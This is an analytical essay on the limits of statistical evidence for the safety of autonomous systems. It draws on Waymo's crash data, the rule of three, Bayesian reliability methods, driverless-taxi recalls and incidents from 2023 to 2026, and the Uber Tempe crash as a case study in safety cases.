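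### From hidden tests to the world's surprises

When the novelties are kept secret, developers cannot prepare an agent for those particular changes, so such preparation cannot explain its success. The novelties may still not be representative of what could happen elsewhere.

If an agent has coped with all 60 novelties that evaluators drew at random from one generator, the formula for trust between agents gives a probability of 61/62, or about 98%, that it will cope with the next draw. The number of games hardly matters, because a thousand games with the same loaded die still test only one novelty. The figure applies only to that generator, and how often a road or a seabed will produce something new must be estimated separately.

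Boult and colleagues object that a procedure that generates novelties from defined worlds and a list of possible transformations can, by definition, reach only a closed set of worlds, however surprising they are to the agent. The Monopoly evaluators also had practical reasons to limit the changes. They designed the simulator so that a novelty would be unlikely to crash an agent, and they ran each agent beforehand to check that it worked. Every novelty therefore had to reach the agent in a form that its software could read. The parking robot's makers cannot ensure this, because a dog may be too low for the robot's sensor to detect.

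The evaluators also were not trying to defeat a particular agent, since they did not know how it worked. A real opponent may study a system to find its weaknesses. Holder and colleagues mention strong Go programs that lost to an unusual encirclement strategy, and they expect such attacks to become harder to anticipate as attackers use AI to find them.

Mistakes made while learning also do more harm on the road than in a game. An agent that loses its first five changed games and wins the next 50 has recovered well, but five collisions before a car adapts would be unacceptable. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls it very dangerous for a self-driving car to learn by reinforcement, a form of trial and error, while it drives. For such a system, the score on the first few encounters matters far more than the final score, and even an average over those encounters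 can hide a fatal first mistake.

Defenders of these experiments can argue that using varied generators, built by independent teams, would make the results a better guide to how agents perform in the world. DARPA partly followed this reasoning when it required each agent to face several tasks from different teams. Developers could go further by using five generators to build an agent and then testing it, unchanged, on a sixth they had never seen. Success would then be evidence that the agent can handle surprises from a new source. But the sample would be small. Even after six successes in six such tests, Laplace's rule of succession would give a probability of only 7/8, or about 88%, that the agent would succeed on a seventh generator, and applying that figure to the world would still assume that the world resembles another generator.

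SAIL-ON's generators were also less independent than their number suggests, because DARPA had the evaluation teams maintain a common classification of novelties. If the classification left something out, all six teams might overlook it. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) brings in other people's ideas by having them help create new versions of Monopoly, but it scores each novelty by how much it changes a baseline agent's win rate. This filters out trivial changes, but it could also remove a change that confuses a more sophisticated agent without affecting the baseline.

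Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, tried to connect laboratory tests to field conditions by mapping possible military novelties to the types in a general theory. The mapping can reveal types that no test has covered, but it cannot by itself show that an agent that has handled a type in a game will cope with it in the field. A new kind of building in Monopoly and a new kind of vessel at sea both belong to an unfamiliar class of object, but the agent reads the building from a list and has to recognise the vessel through spray. Before treating success with the building as evidence that the agent will cope with the vessel, someone would have to show that the vessel is no harder for that agent, and Holder and colleagues report that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

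## What miles driven can prove

The SAIL-ON evaluators had to invent the surprises in their tests, whereas a driverless taxi fleet encounters real ones on public roads. Its crash record is therefore evidence of how it handles real conditions, at least on the streets where it drives. Of the companies running driverless cars in the United States, only Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate how often its cars crash.

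### The record and its human benchmark

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

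| Outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The first row is based on only three crashes. If we treat the 58 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction is 85% to 99%.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo leaves freeways out of it and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. If 32% are unreported, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68). The first two rows of the table don't include this correction, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo's cars.

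Crash rates also have to be compared in the same unit. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human benchmark has to be crashed vehicles per mile. A benchmark of crashes per mile would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

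Waymo's comparison with human drivers still does not account for time of day, because Waymo has no human mileage by hour, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also combines all versions of Waymo's software. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the percentage reduction in each city depends largely on the human figure.

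### Checks by other methods

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

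Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The objection about distracted or drunk drivers remains, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

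In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

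Teoh and colleagues found a smaller difference in San Francisco, where Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes overall than human drivers. For injury crashes, they used a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, because they included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where it drives most. Even with the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate was about 76% below the human rate. The evidence that Waymo has a lower injury crash rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

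Teoh and colleagues had to rely on mileage that Waymo chose to publish and on crash reports that companies write themselves. They found that nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considered the federal data too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

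### The rule of three

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one even if it is no safer than people. Suppose that failures of some kind occur independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then approximately e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, an assessor needs a record so long that a system failing at rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

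e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ (ln 20)/r ≈ 3/r.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applies this to American roads. Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death just to show that its rate was below the human average. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would reach in 8.8 billion miles.

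Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, used a round figure of 300 million miles in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and he calculated that it would need to drive for about 20 years without a death to reach that figure. Waymo's growth has since made that estimate out of date. It added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace its total would pass 300 million in the third quarter.

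Driving 3/r miles is enough only if the record contains no failures. One fatal crash raises the requirement to 4.74/r, or 435 million miles at the RAND rate, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious injuries but does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result.

The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on comparable city roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, twice the RAND rate for deaths. At the higher rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. The 50 million Waymo miles in that study included no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a 33% chance of having none.

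All of this assumes that r stays the same. Koopman objects that each software update can introduce a new defect. Miles driven before the update cannot reveal it, so anyone who counts them has to argue that the update did not make the car worse. r can also change with the surroundings. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Those miles give no estimate for driving in snow, just as the delivery robot's record in clear air gave none for smoke.

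### Failure rates out of reach

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) asks for better than human performance. He puts the acceptable rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which he calls impossible to achieve with today's AI components. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single system running continuously, so a system might achieve the rate without anyone being able to show that it had.

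Running many cars at once shortens the wait. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae, and if all of them drove day and night, they would accumulate 300 million hours in less than nine years. But the result would hold only if there were no failures and the software stayed unchanged throughout. Developers of a system with few copies, such as a controller for one type of power station, cannot shorten the wait this way.

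Two papers made this argument in 1993 about critical software such as aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that testing for such low failure rates would take far too long. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together extremely rarely, but only if their failures were independent. Different programmers can make the same mistake, and testing whether the programs are independent enough would also take far too long.

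Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an assessor may expect after a long period without failures. Suppose that the assessor begins with no preference among possible failure rates. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t/(t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of surviving the next year. That year of running gives almost no support to a claim about the next thousand years. An assessor who ends up believing that the failure rate is 10⁻⁸ must have had most of that confidence before the test began, on other grounds.

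### Adding evidence from before the road

Those other grounds can count, if assessors handle them cautiously. Strigini and others later worked on a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. The conservative version needs only one statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the system meets its design goal", and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

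Suppose that design reviews and earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a car's rate of fatal crashes is at most a tenth of the human rate r. In the worst case, this 90% of the probability lies exactly at r/10. The other 10% lies just above r, where a car is too dangerous but has the best chance of a clean record by luck. After n miles without a fatal crash, the confidence that the rate is no higher than r is at least

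0.9/(0.9 + 0.1e^(−0.9rn)).

This reaches 95% when n is about 0.83/r. At the RAND rate, 76 million miles would be enough instead of 275 million. With a prior confidence of only 50%, 300 million miles would be needed, so the earlier evidence would not have reduced the driving required. At Sifakis's rate, even a prior confidence of 90% would still require about 9,500 years of operation, so the 1993 objection still holds at that rate.

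The method is more useful for deciding how fast to expand operations. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed in 2021 that operators begin with little exposure and use each period of safe operation to justify the next. Suppose, for example, that an assessor is 90% confident that a car has practically no chance of a serious failure over the distances in question, and assumes nothing about its failure rate if that belief is wrong.

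- Before the first million miles, the probability of a failure during them could be as high as 10%.
- After one million without a failure, the probability of one in the next million is at most 2.6%.
- After ten million, it is at most 0.4%.

If the operator instead doubles the total distance at every stage, the limit for each new stage stays at 2.6%. The first stage is the most dangerous, which is a good reason to have a safety driver in the car.

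The 90% has to come from evidence about both the car and the places where it will drive. A wrong assumption about the world counts against that figure, as it does against Rushby's p_nf. An operator can double its mileage by adding cars in Phoenix or by opening in a city with icy hills, but the calculation covers only the added miles in Phoenix.

### The chance that the next encounter is new

A record can also help estimate how often a fleet will meet something it has never met before. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has logged N encounters and sorted them into types, and N₁ of the types have occurred exactly once. The probability that the next encounter belongs to a type missing from the log is approximately

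N₁/N.

To see why, we can remove each of the N encounters from the log in turn and check whether its type appears among the rest. It will be missing in N₁ cases, the ones where the type occurred exactly once. The next real encounter is in much the same position relative to the log as each removed encounter was to the rest.

If a million encounters include 50 types that occurred once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a type missing from the log is 50 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. A fleet with a million encounters a day should then expect about 50 such encounters a day, although some may resemble each other. This method is unusual because it uses data on known events to estimate how often unknown ones will occur, and it partly answers the complaint of Harel and colleagues that theories for such conditions are hard to find. As a fleet and its log grow, new types become a smaller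 share of encounters, but the fleet can still meet dozens every day.

The estimate requires everyone to agree on what counts as a type. If the engineers reclassify 40 of the 50 single occurrences as pedestrians, a type already in the log, N₁ falls to 10 and the estimate falls to 1 in 100,000, even though the streets have not changed. If they record every detail, no two encounters match, and the next one is certain to count as new.

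The estimate also requires a stable world and roughly independent encounters. If 200 cars meet the same carnival procession one afternoon, the log contains 200 encounters, so processions no longer count towards N₁ even though the city has held only one. A log recorded before a new kind of delivery robot appears cannot be used to predict its arrival. If the software classifies something new as a familiar type, that encounter also adds nothing to N₁.

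### Averages and particular situations

Waymo argues that its cars' crash rate would not be so much lower than human drivers' if the cars could not handle many of the challenging situations people face in a lifetime of driving. Its examples are a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. The argument is convincing for these situations because the fleet encounters them regularly, but it is much weaker for rare ones.

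Suppose a certain combination of roadworks and hand signals occurs once in 10 million miles, and the car injures someone every time. Over 271.3 million miles, this would cause about 27 injury crashes. All 27 could be among the 183 that Waymo reports, and the total would still be 82% below the human benchmark. Someone reading the individual crash reports might find the pattern afterwards. According to Infobae, Koopman similarly complains that aggregate safety dashboards can make unusual cases and minor incidents seem less important. A car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything does not appear in the crash figures. Investigators have also looked into several incidents and recalls that do not show up in the averages.

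In some uncommon situations, the cars also request information from a remote human agent, so their low crash rate doesn't measure unsupervised decisions alone. If the agents became unreachable or too busy, the cars would have to handle those situations without help, and the published figures do not separate the miles in which help mattered.

Within these limits, the evidence strongly supports a claim about average harm: Waymo's cars will very probably injure fewer people than human drivers would over the next 50 million miles in the same cities, with similar software and support. An insurer can set a premium on that basis, and a city council can reasonably weigh it when deciding whether to admit the cars. Waymo relies on a separate safety case, not this record, to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release. To know what a car will do at a collapsed building, with hoses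 across the street and no signal for the remote helpers, a fire chief would need evidence about that situation or about how the car handles the conditions that make it difficult.

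## Driverless taxis in unfamiliar situations, 2023 to 2026

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, described this sequence when it suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

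### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a stationary car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it, but it was dangerous in the collision that had actually happened. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

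Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar response causing serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's now does, would have between 2 and 20 such crashes a year.

The crash combined familiar things in a new way, and Cruise's engineers may never have imagined another car throwing someone under theirs. They could still have prepared for it by asking what the car would do if it misclassified a collision, or if someone was lying where its sensors could not detect them properly. Answering either question would have shown them that the car needed to check underneath before it moved.

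### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service.

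GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives figures from public hearings and city records. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. If all the long stops happened at traffic lights that were out, the cars made about one long stop for every four such lights they crossed.

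A rarely used safeguard can fail all at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 cars in a city, each car asks for help once every five hours on average, and a helper needs one minute to answer. The helpers then receive 200 requests an hour and handle an average of 3.3 at a time. If the requests are independent, more than ten will overlap less than 0.1% of the time, so ten helpers are enough.

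If the power fails, each car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in ten. The fleet then makes 20 requests a minute, but the ten helpers can answer only ten. After ten minutes about 90 cars are waiting, and after an hour about 350, the last of which will wait another 35 minutes. The staffing was adequate only as long as the requests had separate causes. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably not reveal the problem, because each car still handles nine signals out of ten by itself.

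Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so helpers may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company manages each car independently. He also suggests, while calling it speculation, that the company may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, or that the cars may have rejected everything the helpers recommended. If the power cut had also taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help.

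Smith, a legal scholar, also questions whether stopping in the road should count as a fallback. The standards body SAE grades driving automation by levels. At level 4, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, whereas at level 3 it may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 may better describe a car that waits for remote help in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what qualifies as minimal risk.

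He calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and Waymo's own account supports him. The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. As its fleet grew, it kept a procedure designed for fewer cars.

Waymo's remedy is to send the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This should shorten the queue for help, but it also means the cars will make decisions unsupervised that helpers used to check. That is safe only if the helpers rarely found anything to correct, and Waymo's account doesn't include a figure for how often they did.

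### School buses and a repair that did not end the problem

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped while children cross. In 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report about one Waymo car. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that the car had approached a stopped bus from a side street and passed in front of it.

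Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars had long included a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. The combination could cause a car already yielding to a school bus to calculate that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The first known case occurred on 22 September, within days of the software's wide release.

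Koopman warned about this kind of defect when he objected to counting miles driven with earlier software. The defect appeared even though nobody had changed the feature that made the cars move.

Waymo's engineers wrote a correction, validated it and installed it in every car between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, and of no collisions. But on 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

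The fact that most of the incidents came after the repair shows that they did not end, but it is little evidence of whether they became rarer. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the completed repair, and more than 50 weeks between the repair and the query. If the repair had made no difference and the fleet had stayed the same size, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the repair. A majority could therefore be consistent with a partial improvement. To measure any improvement, NHTSA would need the number of stopped buses that the cars met in each period.

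Waymo says its cars have received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and an authority to act on it, so having no citations is weaker evidence than a count of encounters in which the cars stayed stopped.

A stopped school bus is not a novel situation, since every American learner driver has to know the rule. The filing also suggests that the cars had detected the bus, so the error lay in the choice they made with correct information. Fisher and colleagues' method for proving properties of an agent's choices addresses this kind of error. The relevant property would be

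□(B bus signalling → ¬A proceed),

meaning that the car never drives on while it believes that a bus is signalling it to stop. A driving system that learns to predict other people's intentions is much harder to check than their agents, whose plans programmers had written, but engineers could still enforce the rule with a simple component that overrides the planner. The override would not help when the car fails to detect the bus, and the recall report does not rule that out as a cause of the later incidents.

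### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company listed 13 times its cars had entered freeway construction zones the following spring. It recalled 3,871 vehicles. The cars had driven past signs closing a ramp or between cones closing a lane. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

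A second recall in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing, NHTSA recall 26E086, which describes eight more incidents and then another three.

| Dates in 2026 | Known incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
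| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, and began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the area of operation on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Added restrictions, then took all its driverless cars off freeways |

After each of Waymo's responses, more of its cars drove into closed lanes. These entries came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may well read them correctly, but the cars in a fleet run the same software, so one confusing closure can mislead every car that reaches it.

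California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency considered the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where there were workers and equipment. The DMV cited two events. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

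The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances" and says that none of the events involved caused a collision or an injury. Its spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology. Part of this defence is reasonable, because a company can report a fault and correct it in all its cars within weeks, which no authority can do for millions of human drivers.

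The lack of collisions is weaker support. If each entry had the same independent risk p of a collision, the chance of 11 entries without one would be (1 − p)¹¹. That is still 5% when p is 24%, so the record cannot rule out a collision rate of nearly one in four entries. The 11 entries are even less informative because several cars entered the same closures.

Closed lanes are not unusual on freeways, though a particular arrangement of cones may well have been new to the software. But the Phoenix construction zones were "pre-planned", according to the filing, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. By October, Waymo had also had two sets of failures to learn from, so these later entries are hard to describe as encounters with the unknown.

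### An officer out of view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, this time over junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash behind it to 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that this is the only collision Waymo has linked to the fault, which the company traced to software that did not reliably keep following an instruction while the officer was out of view.

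The car had perceived the signal and obeyed it. What it lacked was a dependable record that the instruction still applied. Engineers could write the missing requirement as

□(stop signal → (wait W release)),

where W means that the car goes on waiting unless a release comes. The difficulty is in defining the release. If only a wave from the same officer counts, a car will wait forever after the officer goes home. If an apparently clear junction counts, the car will repeat the crash. A remote helper could settle the doubtful cases, but police also direct traffic by hand during power cuts, as they did in San Francisco, and that is when the helpers are busiest.

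Officers direct traffic and large vehicles block the view at junctions every day, so the situation was foreseeable. Even so, Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 6 November, six months after the crash.

### What narrowing the operating area can do

Waymo's immediate response to several of these problems was to shrink its operational design domain, for example by keeping its cars off freeways. How well this works depends on whether the company or the car can tell when a forbidden condition is present. A map shows which roads are freeways, so Waymo can enforce a ban on freeways almost perfectly. To enforce a ban on closed lanes, somebody would have to give the cars a complete list of closures in advance, or each car would have to recognise a closure when it got there. The original fault was that cars failed to recognise closures, and a car with that fault will also fail to detect that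 it has left its domain.

Flooded roads caused similar trouble. In a letter about another recall, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps in every affected car by 20 April 2026. CBS News reported that in May the company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Operators can use a forecast to keep cars off the road during a storm, but not to tell which underpasses have flooded.

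A taxi service cannot exclude other conditions, such as school buses, police officers and failed traffic lights, because its cars could encounter them almost anywhere in a city. A company that says it operates in San Francisco therefore commits to handling whatever happens on the streets there, but a domain defined by places, speeds and weather leaves most of those events unlisted.

To reopen a domain, a company needs evidence about the condition that closed it. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Suppose the agency asked for 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it meets. By the rule of three, Waymo would have to show about 3,000 different closures without an entry, all with the same software. Repeated passes of one set of cones would provide little evidence of how the cars handle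 other closures. Waymo can collect such evidence on freeways, where it is still testing with trained specialists behind the wheel who can intervene.

California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let officials mark out an area electronically during an emergency and order a fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. GSMinfo reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the blackout and spent almost three hours on the line, so a faster way to reach the company would have helped. But an order to leave works only for cars that can still move, and some of Waymo's cars were stopped in the road that day because they were waiting for a person to respond.

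## The Tempe crash and the written safety argument

Five years before the Cruise crash, engineers at Uber also overlooked what their car would do if it misclassified something, and one of their test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety case is meant to raise such questions so that other people can look for mistakes in the developer's reasoning before the system does harm.

### The last six seconds

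On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 miles per hour, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. Investigators from the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data. Their report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

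| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
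| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. The woman's classification changed at least seven times, and each time the software ignored the positions that showed she was walking towards the car's lane.

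Those positions contained enough information to avoid the crash. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane next to the car's, which began about 20 feet from the median, so she had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At that pace, she would cross the 13.6-foot-wide lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact, which is almost exactly what happened. The car was still 243 feet away when she entered the neighbouring lane, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet even within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking.

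Uber also did not design its software to account for jaywalking. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer steer around the woman, and avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39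 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But the design relied on her to notice the danger without a warning, and nobody was supervising the car's decisions while she was looking down.

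### What Uber's staff already knew

The software's model did not include jaywalking, though people at Uber knew it happened. The company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained the operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. The city had put up four signs on the median telling people not to cross there.

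Uber relied on the operator to deal with jaywalkers, and it had evidence that this was a weak safeguard. Its supervisors rarely checked video from the in-car cameras, but between April 2017 and February 2018 their checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. In autumn 2017, Uber nevertheless reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking active. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

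After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber made these corrections within months of identifying the faults.

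### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case contains claims about a system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence or a set of smaller claims supports a larger one. Suppose a developer in Uber's position claims that its car yields to any person on the road. It might support this with four smaller claims:

- **Detection.** The sensors detect every person early enough for the car to stop. The evidence consists of measurements of the sensors' range by day and by night.
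- **Prediction.** The software correctly predicts where each person will go. The evidence is a comparison of its predictions with recorded crossings.
- **Braking.** The car brakes in time whenever it predicts a conflict. The evidence comes from track tests.
- **Supervision.** If the software makes a mistake, the operator takes over in time. The evidence consists of training records and a ban on phones.

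The argument is that a car yields if it detects a person, predicts their path and brakes in time, and that the operator covers any errors. Now suppose that all the recorded crossings took place at crosswalks. They can support the claim about prediction only with an extra premise:

1. The software correctly predicts the path of every person at a crosswalk.
2. Every person on the road is at a crosswalk.
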